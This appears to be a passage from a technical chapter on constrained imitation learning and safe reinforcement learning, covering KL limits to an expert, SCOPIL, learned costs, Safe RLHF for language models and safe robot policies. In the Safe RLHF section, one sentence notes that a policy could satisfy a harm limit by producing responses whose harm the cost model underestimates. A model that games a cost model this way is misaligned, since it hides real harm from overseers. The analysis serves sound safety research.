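maximise ⟨ρ,r⟩ over the valid ρ, subject to D(ρ‖ρ_E) ≤ δ

The multiplier now puts a price on distance:

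L(ρ,λ) = ⟨ρ,r⟩ − λ(D(ρ‖ρ_E) − δ)

If D is convex, the policies within distance δ of the expert form a convex set, and the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. The expert policy satisfies that condition for every δ > 0 because its distance from itself is zero. Unlike a cost limit, which can be impossible to meet, this limit can always be met if the learner can behave as the expert does.

### Tilting the expert towards reward

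In a problem with one state and D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E), setting the derivative of L with respect to ρ(a) to zero gives r(a) − λ log(ρ(a)/ρ_E(a)) = constant. Hence

ρ(a) ∝ ρ_E(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)

This is exponential tilting again, but towards reward instead of away from cost. A large λ keeps the learner near the expert, and as λ approaches zero the learner takes only the most rewarding action. In the two-action problem, the odds of going fast are 1.5·e^(1/λ):

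| λ | Best p, which is also the expected cost | KL(ρ‖ρ_E) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 1.44 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.259 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.484 |

With δ ≈ 0.05, the solution is p = 0.75 and λ* = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, so raising δ by 0.01 would raise the best return by about 0.014.

The learner stays close to the expert, yet its cost rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The limit allows any p from about 0.44 to 0.75, and reward and cost are both highest at p = 0.75. For a large λ, tilting changes the expected cost by roughly Cov(r,c)/λ, where Cov(r,c) is the covariance of reward and cost in the expert's behaviour. If the expert's most rewarding actions are also its most harmful ones, tilting towards reward raises the expected cost.

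*Don't Forget Your Teacher* (Nazari, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) studies this arrangement for organisations that want to improve a trusted procedure without replacing it. One example is an autopilot that should avoid turbulence but otherwise keep to its usual route. A student policy minimises the task's cost while keeping the divergence between its trajectories and a teacher's below δ. The paper proves that the student and the multiplier converge to a locally optimal saddle point if training starts close enough to that point and the multiplier is updated on a slower time scale than the policy.

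If the teacher always takes the same action in each state, KL(ρ‖ρ_E) is infinite for any departure from it. Nazari and colleagues call the problem infeasible when the student disobeys such a teacher, though strictly, copying the teacher exactly is still feasible. They clip the divergence so that the student can disagree completely in a chosen share of the states it visits. This suits a teacher that is merely inefficient, but if the teacher's role is to keep the student safe, the clipped states may be the ones where disagreement does the most damage.

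### What closeness guarantees

When costs lie between 0 and 1, total variation limits how far the learner's expected cost can differ from the expert's, because it is the largest difference that any such function can reveal. The worst case charges 1 wherever the learner spends more time than the expert and 0 elsewhere. Hence

|⟨ρ,c⟩ − ⟨ρ_E,c⟩| ≤ TV(ρ,ρ_E)

The bound holds for every such cost function at once, including ones nobody has thought of. This is the main attraction of constraining distance.

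A limit on KL divergence also limits total variation. Divide the state-action pairs into those the learner visits more often than the expert does and all the others. If the learner spends a share x of its time in the first group and the expert a share y, then x − y is the total variation distance. Merging pairs into groups cannot increase the divergence. For two groups, the second derivative of the divergence with respect to x is 1/(x(1−x)), which is at least 4, so

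KL(ρ‖ρ_E) ≥ 2·TV², and therefore TV ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 thus limits the increase in cost to 0.1 per step. For the tilted policy above, the bound is 0.158 and the actual increase is 0.15, so a general bound could not be much tighter.

An absolute bound of this kind barely limits rare disasters. If the expert has a disaster in one step out of 10,000, an allowance of 0.1 permits a thousand times as many. Using the KL limit directly gives a tighter bound, but still a loose one. With KL(ρ‖ρ_E) ≤ 0.02, the learner's disaster rate can be about 63 times the expert's, and with KL(ρ_E‖ρ) ≤ 0.02 it can be about 200 times. The second limit also allows disasters in 2% of steps when the expert never has any.

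The guarantee is weaker still when the constraint compares only actions in the expert's states. As with the network policies earlier, differences in action accumulate, and the total variation distance between the occupancy measures can be up to 1/(1−γ) times the average distance between the action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that cost rises by at most 0.1 per step requires keeping that average distance to 0.001, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

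### Capping the ratio to the expert

A cap on the density ratio handles rare disasters better:

ρ(s,a) ≤ K·ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair

Multiplying both sides by any non-negative cost and summing gives ⟨ρ,c⟩ ≤ K⟨ρ_E,c⟩. With K = 10, a disaster that happens to the expert in one step out of 10,000 can happen to the learner in at most one out of 1,000, however large its cost. No weaker condition on occupancy measures guarantees this bound for every non-negative cost, because if the learner exceeded the cap on any pair, a cost of 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere would violate the bound.

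The cap is loose for common harms. In the two-action problem, K = 10 does not restrict the learner, since ten times the expert's probability of going fast is more than 1. Holding p at 0.75 would require a cap of 1.25. In general, the learner's expected cost is at most the average cost of the expert's worst 1/K share of steps, which is the same tail average that CVaR measures. A designer concerned about both common and rare harms can impose a KL limit and a cap together.

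The constraints are linear in ρ, so the return problem remains a linear program, but it needs a multiplier for every state-action pair. The ratio is harder to estimate. As with exact matching, a cap based on the estimated ρ_E would forbid every pair missing from the recordings. A discriminator can estimate the ratio for those pairs, because an ideal one outputs q = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). A ratio of 10 then corresponds to q = 10/11. But a recording of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of missing an event that occurs once in 10,000 steps, so the discriminator's estimate is least reliable for the rare events that motivate the cap.

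Capping only the ratio of action probabilities at each step still lets deviations from the expert accumulate over a trajectory. With a cap of 1.05, some 50-step trajectories can become 1.05^50 ≈ 11 times as likely as under the expert.

### SCOPIL and the marble maze

Papadopoulos and Vouros apply the reversed problem to neural networks in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*. Their algorithm, SCOPIL, has access to a task reward and an expert's recordings but never observes a cost. Writing J for return and H for the policy's entropy, its Lagrangian is

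L = −[J(π) + (1−β)αH(π)] + λ[KL(π_E‖π) − βαH(π) − δ]

Training minimises L over the policy and maximises it over λ. The KL term averages over the expert's states, so it equals the behavioural-cloning loss up to a constant. Papadopoulos and Vouros choose this direction of the KL divergence because they have the expert's actions but not its action probabilities. As with cloning under a cost limit, the problem can have a duality gap.

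The entropy bonus appears in both brackets, and β divides it between them. With β = ½, and the factor of ½ absorbed into α, collecting the terms gives

L = −J + λ·KL(π_E‖π) − α(1+λ)H − λδ

The weight on entropy therefore grows with λ. If entropy appeared only beside the return, a large λ would outweigh it and push the policy to reproduce the recorded actions exactly. Papadopoulos and Vouros expect that to worsen the oscillation of the multiplier and hurt performance in unfamiliar states. But entropy also loosens the constraint. The multiplier stops rising when the cloning loss equals δ + αH, so a more random policy may deviate further from the expert. The published settings omit δ, so readers cannot convert the limit into a bound on cost.

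SCOPIL's reinforcement learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which adjusts a multiplier, α, to keep the policy's entropy near a target. SCOPIL has a second multiplier for closeness to the expert, and it updates both by gradient steps alongside the policy.

The test environment is a simulated board that the learner tilts to roll a marble into a hole. The learner has nine actions, one for each combination of tilts along two axes, and up to 200 steps per game. The reward is higher when the marble reaches the hole sooner. Lines and circles on the board mark forbidden areas, but entering them does not affect the reward. For each of three versions of the task, the researchers recorded 40 games, totalling 850 to 1,204 state-action pairs per version. They then trained ten policies per method and tested them from the starting positions of the recorded games.

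The simplest version has one forbidden line and one forbidden circle:

| Method | Violations per game | Reward | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.5 | 19.8 |
| Learned cost (ICRL) | 1.54 | −11.9 | 17.5 |
| SAC, no constraint | 1.99 | −11.3 | 16.8 |

Staying near the demonstrations removed about 96% of the violations but added roughly three steps per game. One of the 40 starting positions already lies in a forbidden area, so about 0.025 violations per game are unavoidable. The inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) baseline trains a classifier on the demonstrations and uses it as a cost. It often drove the marble through the circle, which Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute to the classifier blending routes on the left with routes on the right. When the demonstrations covered both sides of the circle equally, SCOPIL had exactly 0.025 violations per game, apparently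 all from the starting position in the forbidden area.

In the third version, which has seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game, compared with two in total across the 40 demonstrations. The spread across runs was 2.60, so a few bad runs may account for much of the average. Staying close to a careful demonstrator evidently does not guarantee that a policy will avoid violations when the safe path is narrow.

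The ablations provide little support for adapting λ. Fixing λ at 1.05 raised violations to 0.148 per game, but the difference is about one standard error if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs. Removing entropy from the constraint lowered violations to 0.035, but from new starting positions those policies often rolled the marble to the upper right of the board instead of into the hole. Replacing SAC with PPO raised violations to 0.72. The experiments have no plain behavioural-cloning baseline, so they do not show how much the reward adds to copying the expert.

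### Learning the cost as a game

The alternative is to learn a cost from what the expert avoided. This cost can apply to tasks the expert never performed, whereas a limit on distance from the expert ties the learner to the recorded task. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) reason that if an expert passes up a chance to earn more reward, the behaviour it passed up is probably forbidden.

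Their method needs the reward function, the expert's trajectories and a set F of candidate cost functions that contains the true one. It looks for a policy that solves

maximise ⟨ρ,r⟩ subject to max over c in F of ⟨c, ρ − ρ_E⟩ ≤ 0

The left side of the constraint is the test-function distance defined in the section on imitation, with F as the set of test functions. Learning the cost therefore also limits the learner's distance from the expert, with δ = 0. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the learner must match ρ_E exactly and so cannot improve on the expert. If F contains only functions of speed, the learner must keep to the expert's speeds, but its behavior is otherwise unconstrained.

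The game alternates between two steps:

1. For the current cost c, a Lagrangian method finds the policy with the highest return whose cost is no higher than the expert's.
2. The cost player chooses a new c under which the policies found so far cost as much as possible relative to the expert. A regulariser keeps c from changing too abruptly.

The expert is feasible in every round, so an exact solution of the first step always earns at least the expert's return. Kim and colleagues prove that in at least one round, the learner's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most the cost player's average regret times the episode length. With a suitable update, this bound goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The theorem holds even if the expert isn't optimal. It doesn't identify the best round, so they use validation data to choose among the learned costs.

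The learned cost can be wrong even when the policy is safe on the recorded task. Suppose the two-action expert could also take a detour that earns no reward, but never takes it. The expert may avoid the detour because it is dangerous or merely because it is useless, and the recordings fit both explanations. On a new task that rewards the detour, the two explanations lead to opposite behaviour. Entropy bonuses make this ambiguity worse because they make the learner try every action a little, so the cost player gains by forbidding everything the expert did not do.

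Recordings of several tasks with different rewards help if the same cost applies to all of them. An expert who takes the detour when it earns more reward shows that it is allowed. But recovering the cost exactly would require very diverse data. Kim and colleagues give a condition for this that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each optimal and limited by the constraint. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would need 400. Even then, the cost would not be unique up to scale, although Kim and colleagues claim this in a lemma. Occupancy measures sum to one, so adding a constant to every cost leaves the differences between experts unchanged and also fits the data. Fewer tasks are enough to guarantee good average performance on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

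In simulations with a four-legged robot, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line when the candidate costs were linear functions of the relevant quantity. In a harder maze experiment, the robot could pass through walls at a cost of 1 per step, and the learner had to infer the walls from an expert's routes. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed, but a single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. These results come from three random seeds.

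Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with one from the same year by Lindner and colleagues, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the learner to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. Expected cost is linear in ρ, so if every demonstrated policy meets an unknown cost limit, every mixture of them does too. This guarantee allows no extra cost and doesn't require knowing the cost or the limit, but a new task may require behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

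In the reverse problem, the cost is known and the reward is unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn against ignoring the cost limit when inferring the reward, because the inferred reward may already subtract the penalty for cost. If an expert goes fast 30% of the time because the cost limit is 0.3, an inference that ignores the limit can return r − λ*c, which is zero for both actions. A learner with this reward would gain nothing by going fast once the limit was lifted. They prove that a learned reward transfers to arbitrary new dynamics and limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

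### Language models: a reference and a cost limit

Developers of language models often combine closeness with a separate cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. A KL penalty keeps it near a reference model, usually the version from which this training started. Safe RLHF adds a limit on harm, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the combined problem as

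maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ

where x is a prompt and y a response. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the same problem.

The two penalties have different roles. The KL term preserves what the reference model does well, such as writing fluent text, and its weight β is fixed in advance. The cost term limits harm, and its weight λ adapts until the limit holds. For a given λ, the best policy for each prompt is

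π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / β )

In the two-action problem, with the expert as the reference and a cost limit of 0.3, the multiplier is λ* = 1 + 1.253β. The 1 cancels the reward for going fast, as in the return problem, and the 1.253β counteracts the reference's tendency to go fast, as in the imitation problem.

When β is small, the best policy is sensitive to λ. With β = 0.1, λ* is 1.125. If λ is 0.1 too low, the learner goes fast 54% of the time instead of 30%.

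Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach and tested it on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each one safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response, then replace it with a limit on the average cost because the per-response version is hard to train. Very harmless responses can therefore offset harmful ones, even when the limit is lowered to −3, as it was in the second and third rounds of training.

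Their implementation treats the KL term in an unusual way. It subtracts half of the penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, then divides the whole objective by 1 + λ:

[ r − (β/2)k − λ(c + (β/2)k) ] / (1+λ) = (r − λc)/(1+λ) − (β/2)k

where k = log(π/π_ref). The weight on closeness is therefore always β/2, or 0.05 in their experiments, however large λ becomes. Relative to the reward it grows in proportion to 1 + λ, just as the entropy bonus does in SCOPIL. But SCOPIL's entropy also affects the multiplier update, whereas here λ responds only to the average output of the cost model, so the KL term doesn't shift the limit.

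The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α·λ_k·(average cost − limit)

This update keeps λ positive but makes it slow to recover from small values. With the first round's step size of 0.01 and an average cost one unit over the limit, λ rises by about 1% per update when it is 1, but by only 0.1% when it is 0.1. After a long period of harmless responses, λ could therefore be slow to rise when the cost next exceeds the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, keeps the same update and placement of the KL term.

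After three rounds, human annotators judged 2.45% of responses on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human ratings of helpfulness rose. Staying close to Alpaca could not by itself have produced this drop in harmful responses, since a KL divergence of at most 0.02 from Alpaca would have kept their share above 43%. The reference is trusted for its language but not its safety. Because each round starts from the previous round's model, the reference also changes, and the penalty does not directly restrict the total distance from Alpaca.

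The evidence for adapting the multiplier is less clear. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Low weights sacrificed harmlessness and high weights sacrificed helpfulness, while the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive method. In theory, a KL penalty makes training at the fixed weight λ* equivalent to solving the constrained problem. The adaptive method's advantage must then come from λ* not being among the weights tested, from the changing weight during training, or from differences in how the methods scale the KL term. The comparison used GPT-4 as the judge and doesn't separate these explanations.

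The limit also applies to predicted harm. In the second and third rounds, the cost models misclassified about 15% of test responses as safe or unsafe, so a policy could meet the limit by producing responses whose harm the cost model underestimates.

Later methods change parts of this design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier. A fixed penalty can solve the constrained problem exactly if it applies only to expected cost above the limit and its weight is at least λ*, because no gain in return from exceeding the limit can then outweigh the penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two methods that address the weakness of averages: HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised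 learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* itself introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations first

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers typically pretrain such a model on images and text from the web, then fine-tune it by behavioural cloning on robot demonstrations. Some recent work adds a stage that aligns the model with human preferences or with the results of physical trials.

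*SafeVLA* (2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning for this last stage. The method elicits a wide range of unsafe behaviour, treats the task as a CMDP and trains the model to do the task within limits on cost. The model learns its skills through cloning and then learns to use them safely under the cost constraint. Safe RLHF's KL term penalises distance from the reference policy throughout training, whereas cloning only sets the starting point. Unless the later objective includes a similar penalty, only the size and number of updates limit how far the robot moves from its demonstrations. The *SafeVLA* project reports that the learned constraints carry over to unfamiliar scenes and tasks.

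Constrained training requires an estimate of each action's safety cost, and a real robot would have to cause damage to measure it. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts future costs with a video world model, a network that generates what the camera would see after a given action. The policy can then learn from simulated accidents, but only those the world model predicts correctly.

Two other methods address the limits of an expected-cost constraint. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot without explicit limits during deployment, so it adds a safety layer that needs no further training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid danger. The policy learns to maximize reward in states the critic rates as safe and to recover in the others, so the two aims are not traded off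 through a single Lagrange multiplier. Across five benchmarks, cumulative cost was on average 57% lower than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 0.13 higher. The critic was trained on safety scores from a vision-language model, which removes the need for manual cost labels but makes the robot's safety depend on what that model detects in an image.
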